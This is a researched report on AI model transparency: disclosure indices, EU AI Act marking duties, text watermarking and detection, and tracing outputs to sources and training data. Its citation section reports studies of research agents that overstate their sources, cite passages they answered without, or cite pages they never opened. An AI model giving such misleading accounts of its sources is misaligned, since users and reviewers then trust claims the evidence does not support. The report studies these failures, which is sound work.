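
The researchers also rewrote the indicators, added new ones on how companies acquire data, and made several others harder to satisfy (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). A company that disclosed exactly as much as before could therefore lose points. Amazon lost 2, Anthropic 5, Google 6 and OpenAI 14, and the smaller drops could easily come from the changes to the indicators.

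Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29, which is harder to attribute to the questions alone. In 2024 every company scored had submitted its own report, and these reports disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. In 2025 the researchers had to compile the information themselves for six companies, including Mistral, which probably lowered its score. Meta did submit a report. Some companies also clearly disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Transparency therefore got worse at some companies, but the index cannot show by how much overall.

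The latest edition came out in December 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), it scored models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. All three now have newer successors. Buyers can use the scores to judge how open a company tends to be, but they should check the documents for the model they intend to use.

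### Does disclosure hold developers to account?

The argument for disclosure is that people can hold a developer responsible only for what they can find out. If a developer reveals where its data came from, a publisher can sue, a customer can choose a competitor and a regulator can order a correction. A developer that expects this has a reason to be careful.

Disclosure works only if it contains what the reader needs. Like Company, a Hungarian press publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the case reached the EU's highest court. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the court that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles, and that the questions about training were therefore hypothetical. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* points out that rightsholders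 have to prove that a developer used their content, and that the AI Office will not check individual works for them. A list of the top 10% of crawled domains might help a large publisher prove this, but it might leave out a small one.

Shen and colleagues think a publisher in this position needs to be able to ask whether a particular document was in the training data, but the EU and California require only general descriptions. Disclosures also have to be accurate, and the researchers cite American food labels as a warning. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of randomly sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels. Bommasani, who helped write the EU's documentation form and the index, also co-wrote this paper, so the criticism comes partly from people who want disclosure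 to succeed.

Developers object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. A competitor that knew which data a developer had chosen, and how it had filtered them, could skip months of expensive experiments. This concern is reasonable for a complete training recipe. Under the EU form, the more sensitive details go only to authorities, which must keep them confidential. IBM's score of 95 also shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, although IBM sells mainly to other companies and may have less to lose than a developer competing for the most capable model. The objection is much weaker for test results, because a competitor learns little about how to build a model from knowing that it omits a third of the guards in a state diagram.

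Developers may be secretive for a less respectable reason, to avoid being sued over what they disclose. Shen and colleagues note that a developer may rationally prefer a small penalty for breaking a transparency law to a large copyright claim. This is plausible, since Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. But if the developer did infringe copyright, the lawsuit holds it accountable, and the developer's wish to avoid it is a reason to enforce transparency laws more strongly.

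Security is a better reason to keep some things private. Describing in detail how a company guards its weights would help a thief, and describing its safeguards in full could help someone get around them. Here too, a developer can inform a regulator in confidence. The regulator then becomes a target itself, and the EU code requires everyone who receives the information to protect it against cyberattacks. Security justifies withholding specific details, but not the names of the datasets or the date of the last model update.

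The objection I would take most seriously as a regulator is that hardly anyone can use what developers disclose.

Shen and colleagues cite legal scholars who found that most people neither understand nor benefit from the excessive information that disclosure laws produce. A rider is unlikely to read a training summary before asking the bicycle app about a warm battery. Specialists can read it for the rider, as the AI Accountability Lab did, but even the lab found little it could act on. Vague documents for the general public therefore achieve little. The case for disclosure is stronger when an engineer or regulator asks for a specific fact and somebody can check the answer.

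### Does disclosure make a model less capable?

Describing a model after training does not change its weights, so doing so does not directly reduce its capability, measured as task performance at equal training compute. Disclosure does take staff time, and it may shrink the developer's lead over competitors.

Disclosure could affect capability indirectly. A developer that has to name its sources might leave out a useful collection of engineering textbooks for fear of a lawsuit, and its model might be worse at engineering. The cause would be copyright law as much as disclosure. Developers might also invest less in new advances if competitors could copy every one. Wan and colleagues still list the costs of transparency among the open questions. Comparing the scores of IBM and xAI would not settle whether disclosure affects capability, because the two companies also differ in their budgets,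 data and customers.

### Choosing a model for the battery assistant

The information the bicycle firm can demand depends on its role. If it builds a language model into its riders' app, it is a downstream provider and should receive that part of the form. If it buys a finished diagram assistant as a design tool, the assistant's maker is the downstream provider, and the bicycle firm has to get the information through its contract.

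The form would give the maximum input size, so an engineer could check whether all 40 requirements and the retrieved specifications fit into one prompt. It would also show whether the provider intended the model for this kind of work and whether it had adapted the model from an older one. The firm would learn what kinds of training data were used, such as crawled web pages and licensed datasets, but probably not whether they contained many state diagrams.

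Published test scores could mislead the firm. Suppose model A finds 60% of the guards in a public set of diagrams and model B finds 75%. If B's training data included the experts' answers for those diagrams, A might do better on the firm's own batteries. Developers rarely disclose train-test overlap, so the firm cannot tell from the scores alone which model would suit its batteries better.

A downstream provider could ask the model's provider how often the model omits guards. If the model's provider withholds information that the AI Act obliges it to supply, the downstream provider can complain to the Commission through the channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The downstream provider must identify itself and give reasons. The code obliges signatories to share information, but a provider that has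 never tested its model on state diagrams has no error rate to share, so the downstream provider would have to run the test itself.

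## Recording and marking how an output was made

Model documentation describes the model in general, so the bicycle firm cannot use it to find out what input the assistant received on the day it left out the cut-off. The firm needs the generation record, which somebody has to save when the assistant draws the diagram because it is hard to reconstruct later. People outside the firm usually get only the finished file, so they depend on whatever mark the software has put in it.

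### Origin tags on an electric bicycle

In 2026, engineering researchers proposed a way to keep generation records inside the product record that firms already maintain. They tried it on a project to convert an ordinary bicycle to electric.

Software first reads the old bicycle's specifications, test reports and parts lists. From these it builds a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are things, such as a battery, and whose links are the relations between them. The software tags everything it extracts as AIN0, short for "Artificial Intelligence Node 0". Engineers then add what the documents leave out, such as which motors they can currently buy, under the tag HN0, with H for human. The tags record only where an item came from, not whether it is correct.

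The software then compares the graph with an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of parts a bicycle can have and the properties each must have. It looks for the term that best fits each node, based on the wording and the neighbouring nodes, and checks that the node has the required properties. Nodes that pass move up to AIN1 or HN1. In the trial, the battery and the motor matched exactly. A speed regulator that an engineer had added matched nothing in the ontology and stayed at HN0.

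Every new or changed item opens a change request, and human reviewers decide whether to admit the item, put it on hold or discard it. They rejected a speed regulator that the software had proposed, but the system kept the entry so that the software would not propose it again. The language model can retrieve only admitted items. When an engineer asked about the legal limit on motor assistance, the model received the admitted figure of 25 km/h, and its answer linked to the supporting legal documents.

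Engineers can also ask for part of a SysML v2 model. The software then restricts the language model to tokens that the notation allows (constrained decoding). The software stores each proposal with the exact prompt, the identifiers of the retrieved items, the model version and the decoding limits. A proposal changes the official design only after a reviewer accepts it. A firm can base rules on the tags, such as letting only HN1 items influence safety-related settings.

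In the battery case, an engineer could check such a record to see whether the model received requirement 17. The firm could also add a rule to the ontology that every battery needs a maximum charging temperature. An old specification without one would then stay at level zero, where the model could not retrieve it. Neither measure checks that the finished diagram contains the cut-off, so a reviewer still has to compare the diagram with the requirements.

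The trial showed that the steps work together on one project and that a reviewer can trace a proposal back to its prompt and evidence. However, the trial was a worked example by the method's designers, who reported no error counts, review times or comparison with a team working in the usual way. They conclude that the method reduces redundant development, but the trial did not measure this. They also concede that firms rarely have the extensive ontologies the method needs. They expect automation to keep the extra work small, but this is uncertain because every new item opens a change request.

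### Why a record may not reproduce the diagram

The model samples its tokens, so an engineer who reruns a stored prompt may well get a different diagram, even though the researchers call the outputs reproducible. If the diagram is 500 tokens long and the model has a 99% chance of producing the same token as before at each step, it would reproduce the whole diagram in fewer than 1% of runs.

Always taking the token with the highest score removes the random draw, but a hosted model's output may still vary. Its servers process many customers' prompts together, and the grouping can affect rounding in the calculations. If two tokens have almost the same score, the rounding can determine which one the model writes, and everything after it may change.

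The provider may also change the software behind a model's name. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company has been adding watermarks to models it released before August 2026, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. This changes how the software draws tokens, but the model's name stays the same. Anthropic announced this change, but a provider could adjust a filter or a hidden instruction without telling anyone, and the customer's records would show the same model name before and after.

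A firm that wants to come close to repeating an output should store the full text the model received, including the retrieved passages themselves, because a document's identifier may no longer lead to the same text after someone edits the document. It also needs the dated model version, the temperature and other sampling settings, any decoding limits, and the seed for the random number generator, if the provider lets customers set one. A firm that runs the model itself can also keep the weights and software and rerun the prompt on the same type of hardware.

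If the firm has kept the diagram the programmer worked from, it often does not need to repeat the output exactly. To find out why the cut-off is missing, the engineer has to rerun the prompt with changes, such as a corrected battery specification. This works only while the provider still offers the model, so the firm should run these tests soon after it discovers the fault and store the results with the record.

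### Signed metadata

When software exports a diagram as a picture, it can attach a note that a model made the diagram. To protect the note, the software computes a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture. It then signs the note and the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the note and whether the picture has changed since.

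C2PA is the main standard for notes that record how a file was made, and camera makers and photo editors also use it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude attaches a C2PA note to files such as PNG and JPG images. The note records that Claude made or processed the file, but not who asked for it or what the prompt was. Anyone can read the note with a free tool.

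Metadata is easy to lose because it is stored alongside the picture, not in it. *SynthID-Image* (2025) notes that people often strip it by accident, for example by converting a file to another format. The paper describes Google's alternative, an invisible watermark that software adds to the finished image, whichever model produced it. The watermark can also carry a little data, which Google can adapt to different models and uses.

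### How a text watermark works

Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a text watermark has to be in the choice of words. In one common method, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to select a share γ of the vocabulary as a "green list", then slightly raises the scores of those tokens before the model draws the next token. The list changes at every step, and the text reads normally. A detector with the same key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens.

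Without a watermark, each token has a chance γ of being green. A text of T tokens then contains γT green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). If the detector finds g green tokens, it computes how many standard deviations this is above the average:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Suppose γ is 0.5 and 65% of the tokens are green. A text of 200 tokens then has 130 green ones, where 100 would be expected by chance. The standard deviation is about 7.1, so z ≈ 4.2. Text without a watermark scores that high about once in 90,000 times. With 50 tokens, the same 65% gives z ≈ 2.1, which text without a watermark reaches about once in 60 times. A firm that checked thousands of short notes with a threshold of 2.1 would get many false alarms.

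Short texts are therefore hard to mark, and so are texts that leave the model little choice of words. Code and diagram notation tend to leave little choice, since almost nothing but "ing" can follow "state Charg". With 55% green tokens instead of 65%, the detector needs 1,800 tokens to reach a z of 4.2. The formula also treats every token as independent evidence, but engineering documents repeat many phrases, and a repeated phrase adds less evidence because it mostly repeats the same green tokens.

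SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed and Google uses in Gemini, adds its watermark through the random draw of each token instead of through the scores. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method with a small tournament. The software draws eight candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. The key and the last four tokens determine a random value of 0 or 1 for each candidate. The candidates compete in pairs, and the higher value wins, with ties settled at random. The winners get new values for the next round, and the winner of the third round becomes the next token.

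If only two candidates meet in each match, every token keeps the probability the model gave it, on average over the random values. More candidates per match make the watermark stronger but reduce text quality. The detector averages the values of all the tokens in a text, and this average should be about 0.5 without a watermark. *Scalable watermarking* also proposes a detector trained on examples, but *TextSeal* (2026) uses a z-score instead, reporting that the trained detector got sharply worse on unfamiliar kinds of text.

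A fixed key makes answers to the same prompt more alike, even when the probabilities stay the same on average. This might matter to a designer who asks for ten descriptions of a concept and wants ten different ideas.

### Effects on quality and speed

In the largest trial, Dathathri and colleagues compared user feedback on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no significant difference between watermarked and unwatermarked responses. People who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. Watermarking added negligible delay because drawing a token is a tiny part of the calculation.

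Watermarking can still slow down systems where a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them. For these systems, Dathathri and colleagues offer one version that keeps the watermark strong but may slow the model down, and another that keeps the speed but may weaken the watermark.

A thumbs-up from a chatbot user is weak evidence about engineering work, though, because the user may not notice that a state diagram lacks a temperature limit. Tests of code are more informative because a program can check whether the output works. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) ran the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two models with downloadable weights. On prose, the watermark had no more effect than a change of random seed. On code, correctness fell by three percentage points with one model and by too little to measure with the other, and the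 detector identified watermarked code hardly better than chance.

Claude's watermark is a variant of SynthID-Text. Anthropic reports that its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, and a negligible effect on speed. Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic has not released matching outputs with and without the watermark. Their own results come from other models, so they do not settle whether the watermark affects Claude's output. On current evidence, the loss of capability is probably close to zero for prose and small for code.

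### What a detector can establish

A text watermark usually survives light editing, but thorough paraphrasing removes it. Anthropic warns that several older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not mark text reliably when the customer changes the temperature. Engineers often lower the temperature to get repeatable drafts, so they could produce unmarked text without meaning to. A missing watermark is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote a specification.

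A watermark doesn't show who made the design decisions in a document. If an engineer writes the battery requirements in German and has Claude translate them, the English version carries the watermark because Claude chose every word, although the engineer made every design decision. Nobody could use the watermark to find the prompt either. Anthropic says that the watermark contains nothing about the user or the organisation. Nemecek and colleagues note that outsiders cannot confirm this, because a provider could secretly give each customer a different key and then identify the customer by checking which key matches.

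A court would also want to know how often the detector is wrong. *Watermarking* (2026) argues that a good average score on a benchmark does not guarantee the detector's accuracy on the next document. It proposes calibrating detectors with two separate error limits, one for attributing a text to a model that did not write it and one for clearing a text that the model wrote.

### Article 50 and engineering designs

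Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty began on 2 August 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that systems already on the market had until 2 December. The maximum fine is the same as for providers of general-purpose models, except that small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two amounts instead of the higher.

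The duty falls on the provider, so a firm that only uses a bought assistant does not have to mark anything under this paragraph. But it can become a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a company that modifies an existing system with new training data and puts it into service under its own name. A bicycle firm that fine-tuned a diagram assistant on its own drawings could also count as a provider.

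The guidelines, dated 20 July 2026, are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Three points in the guidelines exempt much of what engineers generate.

Point 61 covers 3D images, 3D videos and virtual reality, but not the point clouds and 3D meshes used to generate them. A provider would therefore have to mark a picture of a battery case but not the mesh it was rendered from.

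Point 68 excludes source code, its comments and machine-readable specifications. A CAD script is source code, and a SysML v2 model in text form is probably excluded too. The law therefore does not require watermarks on code, where they work worst. The same point excludes outputs used only in closed product-development workflows, unless they are the system's final text, image, audio or video output.

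Point 87 exempts some industrial and business-to-business systems from marking, but never systems for consumers or the public. An exempt system must meet three conditions. Its output must be strictly technical, and the Commission gives engineering designs as an example. The output must be meant only for a limited, predefined group of professionals within the organisations of the provider and the deployer (the firm that uses the system). It must also not be intended for sharing or use outside the company, and safeguards such as role-based access must prevent foreseeable misuse. An engineering drawing that the firm plans to send to a supplier therefore does not qualify.

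Providers can show that they comply by signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which is separate from the code for general-purpose models. The Commission says about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Signatories must normally mark images, audio, video and "containerised" text, such as a PDF or Word file, with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Free-form text needs only the watermark because it cannot carry metadata.

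Very short text is exempt, and free-form text must be watermarked only above 200 tokens. The law firm Paul, Weiss puts this at about 150 words and notes that the threshold may fall as the technology improves. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) cites Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, as saying that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. Short texts also provide too little evidence of a watermark, as the formula for z shows, which is another reason for a threshold.

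Signatories must offer a way to detect their marks, but they may restrict the detector for free-form text to verified experts while it remains less reliable. By 2 February 2027 they must also make their detectors work together, so that people do not have to try each provider's tool in turn. The code does not commit providers to keeping customers' prompts, so the bicycle firm has to keep its own generation records.

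### The battery diagram inside and outside the company

The marking duty depends on the form in which the assistant outputs the diagram and on who is meant to see it. The table assumes that the assistant's provider has signed the code.

| Output | Marking by the provider | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Draft diagram in a restricted internal tool | Probably none | Meets the conditions of point 87 if it stays inside |
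| SysML v2 text file for a software supplier | Probably none | Machine-readable specification, point 68 |
| PNG of the diagram for a service manual | Signed metadata and watermark | Image intended for outsiders |
| 300-token description of the charging states, pasted into an email to a supplier | Watermark | Free-form text above 200 tokens |
| Mesh of the battery case | None | Point 61 |

A draft may carry a mark even where the law does not require one. Anthropic marks the text of all supported Claude models wherever customers use them. A provider of a general assistant also cannot easily tell which diagrams will stay inside a company.

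Before the firm sends anything out, it should ask whether the assistant's provider has relied on point 87. If so, the tool may produce unmarked pictures on the understanding that nobody outside the firm will see them. The firm would then have to get the provider to switch marking on or keep those pictures in-house.

Suppose the engineer adds the 45 °C cut-off to the diagram by hand and exports it for the service manual. Under the guidelines, content that mixes human and AI work still counts as synthetic. But the drawing program may drop the metadata, and if the engineer redraws the whole diagram, the new version will lose the watermark too. The assistant's terms of use probably forbid deliberately removing metadata, because the code requires signatories to include that ban, but the ban does not prevent accidental loss.

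For the rider's app, the bicycle firm is itself a provider because it offers the system under its own name. It must tell riders they are dealing with an AI and make sure the answers are marked, although it may rely on the model supplier's watermark. Most answers about a warm battery will be shorter than 200 tokens and need no watermark under the code. If the model ran on a display built into the handlebars, mainly gave instructions and had no way to export its output, a single layer of marking would be enough for longer answers too.

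A supplier who finds a mark in the exported diagram learns that a model was probably involved, but not whether the model was given requirement 17. Only the firm can look that up. The simplest way to connect the diagram to its generation record is to print a drawing number on the diagram, as engineers have long done, and store the same number in the record. The number remains readable after a screenshot or a file conversion, so a safety assessor who finds the diagram a year later can ask the firm for the right record.

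## Tracing an output to its sources and training data

A generation record lists the passages that the assistant received, but not which of them shaped the output or what the model had already learned in training. Many assistants therefore put a link to a source after each statement. The link often falls well short of proving where the statement came from, though readers tend to take it as proof.

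### Four things a source link can mean

Suppose the bicycle firm asks its assistant for the highest safe charging temperature, and the assistant answers "45 °C" with a link to the cell maker's datasheet. A link like this can mean that the software retrieved the document, that the document supports the statement, that the model used the document, or that the output would have been different without it.

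The software may have retrieved a datasheet that doesn't support the answer. For example, the datasheet might list 45 °C as the maximum temperature for storing the cells but a lower maximum for charging them.

A datasheet may support a model's answer even though the model never used it. Many lithium-ion cells have a charging limit of 45 °C, so the model could have produced that number from its training data. An engineer can test this by changing the figure in the datasheet to 40 °C and asking again. If the model still outputs 45 °C, it didn't take the number from the datasheet.

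The model may also have used the datasheet even though its answer would have been the same without it. Suppose the edited datasheet does change the answer to 40 °C, but when the engineer deletes the datasheet, the model outputs 45 °C again because it takes that limit from requirement 17.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on it. The paper uses "post-rationalization" for when a model answers from memory and then cites a document that happens to agree. Its definition of faithfulness doesn't distinguish between using a document and depending on it, but a tester has to. Deleting the datasheet in the last example would leave the answer unchanged, which would make a faithful citation look unfaithful.

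The old battery's specification may have caused the assistant to omit the cut-off, but links can't show this because an assistant can't attach a link to something it left out.

### How an assistant adds citations

Usually, software numbers the retrieved passages and instructs the model to end each sentence with the number of its source. The model generates "[3]" as tokens, just like the rest of the sentence, and the software turns it into a link. This doesn't guarantee that the number matches the passage that influenced the sentence. Other systems write the answer first and then look for matching documents. Wallat and colleagues consider citations added this way unfaithful by design.

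Chatbots that search the web find far more pages than they cite. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied chats donated by 613 users of four chatbots and ran 1,000 of the prompts through newer models. In the donated chats, ChatGPT's searches returned about 43 web addresses per prompt, and it cited roughly 13% of its search results. Across ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in pages the chatbot had found but not cited, so a statement without a link may still come from a document. A further 15% to 20% or more of claims had no support in any page the chatbot had found.

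### How often the source supports the statement

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by having them write cited reports on 130 research questions, then using a language model to check each citation against the linked web page. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the cited facts. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

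These figures may be too low. When a passage had one link at the end, the software tested every unlinked sentence before it against that link. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The fall with more searching is harder to dismiss because the counting rules stayed the same.

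In an audit of 4,649 biomedical citations, *OpenBioRQ* (2026) found that 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. Counting partial support as correct raises the accuracy from 37% to 84%.

Newer systems still make claims that are stronger than their sources support. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined the main conclusions of reports from seven systems. One agent collected evidence for each conclusion from the cited documents, another collected evidence against it, and a judge scored how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence. For every system and every set of questions, at least 22% of conclusions were materially too strong. The figure was about half for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. In a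 battery project, a report might say without qualification that the cells tolerate fast charging, with a working link to a test done only at 25 °C.

Some errors arise when agents pass text to each other. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced faulty sentences back through systems in which several agents search, take notes and write. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports came from the main agent, which assembles the report. About 31% of that agent's errors were statements its notes did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes. Agents that summarised a single document made far fewer mistakes than most others. The researchers then told the main agent to avoid uncited information and gave it passages from the sources instead of another agent's notes, which raised the share of supported claims by 5% without making the reports worse.

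### How often the model used the source

Wallat and colleagues tested the faithfulness of citations by copying a few words from a model's answer into a passage it had not cited, then asking the question again. If the model now cited that passage, it had probably chosen its citation by matching words. Command R+, a model trained to cite its sources, cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from a random document and in 57% when it was relevant.

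Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, added a comparison without the planted words, and counted a citation only if it belonged to the same claim as before. The planted words moved 9% to 15% of citations on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model trained with rewards for correct answers did no better overall. But a moved citation doesn't prove the answer came from memory, because the model may have read the right passage and cited the wrong one.

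*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) used a more direct test. It took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, changed it throughout the passages and asked the question again. Across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, between 1.2% and 15.7% of testable claims kept the original value, which meant the model had answered from memory. The rate depends on how believable the change is. For the largest model, 13.3% of claims kept the original date when dates were changed by 18 to 40 years, but 8.5% did when they were changed by 2 to 5 years.

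The four largest models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, so a citation is almost no evidence that the model used the passage. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at finding these cases. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the nature of the check, since a model that answers from memory can still cite a passage that agrees with it. But the software also failed to detect that the edited passages contradicted the claims, so it probably handled numbers poorly too.

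Models are more likely to answer from memory when a fact is common. The 7-billion-weight Qwen model did so 13.2% of the time when it could give the value without any documents, and 2.9% of the time when it could not. An engineer should therefore be more suspicious of a familiar limit such as 45 °C than of a number found only in the firm's own specifications. These rates may not apply to the much larger models that firms rent.

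### Searching the training data for matching text

If a model produced a number from memory, the number came from its training data. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, takes a few seconds to search trillions of tokens of training data for phrases from a model's answer (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025).

The software prepares a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For the word "banana" the order is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. Every phrase in the training data begins one of these entries, so the software can look it up as a person would in a dictionary. From each position in the answer, it finds the longest phrase that also occurs in the training data, and it drops phrases that lie inside longer ones. It keeps the phrases with the least common tokens, which favours long and unusual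 ones, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and the answer.

The OLMo-2 model's training data contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. Tracing an average answer of 458 tokens took 4.46 seconds on a machine without graphics processors, but the index needed 40 terabytes of fast storage. The search runs after the model has answered, so it doesn't affect the model's capability.

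Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the output or as evidence that it is true. Thousands of documents may contain "above 45 °C", and the model might have written the phrase even if any one of them had been missing from its training data. Matching also fails when a model changes the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method on code fragments of more than 15 tokens, because every renamed variable interrupts the match. A CAD script could copy a part exactly but go undetected because it uses the name "bore" instead of "hole_diameter".

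### Estimating the influence of a training example

Researchers also try to find training examples that shaped an output without matching it word for word. They estimate how the output would change if one example had counted slightly more in training. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, derive the standard formula:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

θ is the list of trained weights, z is the training example, and L(z) is the loss on that example, which is higher when the model predicts it less well. f(θ) is the quantity the engineer wants to explain, such as the probability of the token "45". ∇ is the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry per weight, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the product is a single number. H is the Hessian, a square table of how the slope of the average training loss for each weight changes when any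 weight changes, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

The formula assumes that training ended at a minimum, where the average loss has zero slope. Giving z an extra weight ε in the average adds a slope of ε∇L(z), and the model's parameters must shift until the total slope is zero again. A small shift Δ changes the slope by HΔ, so Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z). Multiplying Δ by ∇f(θ)ᵀ gives the change in f, and dividing that by ε gives the influence. Removing one of n examples corresponds to ε = −1/n.

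In a simple example, a model has a single weight θ, its guess at the charging limit, and is trained on four documents that give limits of 45, 45, 45 and 60 °C. If the loss is (θ − y)², where y is the limit in the document, training sets θ to the mean, 48.75. The output to explain is the guess itself, so f(θ) = θ and ∇f = 1. The second derivative of the loss is 2, so H = 2. For the 60 °C document, ∇L = 2 × (48.75 − 60) = −22.5, and its influence is −1 × ½ × (−22.5) = 11.25. The formula predicts that removing this document will lower the guess by 11.25 / 4, or about 2.8, to 45.9, but retraining on the other three documents gives 45.

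The estimate improves with more data. If 99 documents give a value of 45 and one gives 60, the formula predicts that removing the one with 60 will lower the guess by 0.1485, and the actual fall is 0.15. But removing any one of the other 99 changes the guess by less than 0.002, even though together they almost completely determine it. When many documents contain the same fact, each can have a tiny influence.

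### Why H is too large and what researchers use instead

H has one row and one column per weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it has 49 quintillion entries, which would need about 98 million terabytes at two bytes each. It may also have no usable inverse, because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum and because the loss hardly changes along many directions in the space of weights.

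Researchers often replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a related table without negative curvature, and add a small constant along its diagonal so that an inverse always exists. This changes the question slightly. The estimate now predicts what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model while keeping its other answers close to what they were, which is not the same as retraining it. The table is still far too large, so researchers simplify further:

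| Method | How it avoids the full table | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Ignores curvature and compares the gradients of the output and the example | Gradients from the finished model |
| TracIn | Adds up such comparisons over several stages of training | Saved copies of the model from those stages |
| K-FAC | Treats each layer separately and approximates its part of the table with two small ones | A pass over the training data |
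| EK-FAC | Corrects the strength of the curvature in K-FAC | Another pass over the data |
| TRAK | Treats the model as linear and compresses the gradients at random | Usually several trained models |
| TrackStar | Compresses the gradients and estimates curvature from how they vary together | A pass over the training data |

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, K-FAC stores about 34 million numbers instead of 281 trillion.

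### How well the estimates predict retraining

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC by retraining models. The researchers trained GPT-2-type models, which have at most a few hundred million weights, on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical construction. If a model could no longer handle that fact or construction, the researchers knew the removed sentences had taught it and could check whether those sentences had high influence scores. On average, the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or construction.

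Evidence on larger models is less direct. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an earlier study of models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30% to 55% of cases. These percentages measure how often the method finds relevant documents, but not what would happen if a developer removed them and retrained the model.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows one reason for the poor results: TRAK and EK-FAC find a smaller share of the right documents when many documents teach the same fact. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so only their own documents could have taught the model those facts. With one document per function, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 per function,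 it found fewer than 10%, and EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Keyword search did well throughout because the function names were distinctive.

Part of the problem was the usual loss, which multiplies a token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If a model is 99% sure of a token, only 1% of the gradient remains, even if that token states the fact. A loss without this factor improved results on a separate retraining test by up to 4.9 times. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that other researchers still find only a weak relation between influence scores and the actual effect of changing the data. For now, an influence score can help someone choose which documents to read, but it is too unreliable to prove in court where an output came from.

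The method also requires a lot of storage and computation. A gradient has one entry per model weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Storing the gradients for a million training examples would take 14 petabytes. Compressing each gradient to 10,000 numbers reduces this to 20 gigabytes, but computing the gradients still takes roughly as much work as training on those examples once. Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of 5 million sentences because scoring everything would have taken too much computation.

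### Images and geometry

When a model generates pictures or shapes, a firm usually wants to know whether the design copies a protected one. The training data may not matter if the protected design is registered in the EU, because its owner can object to a product that makes the same overall impression even if the product's designer never saw the original. Copyright and unregistered design rights protect only against copying, so in those cases it matters whether the original was in the training data.

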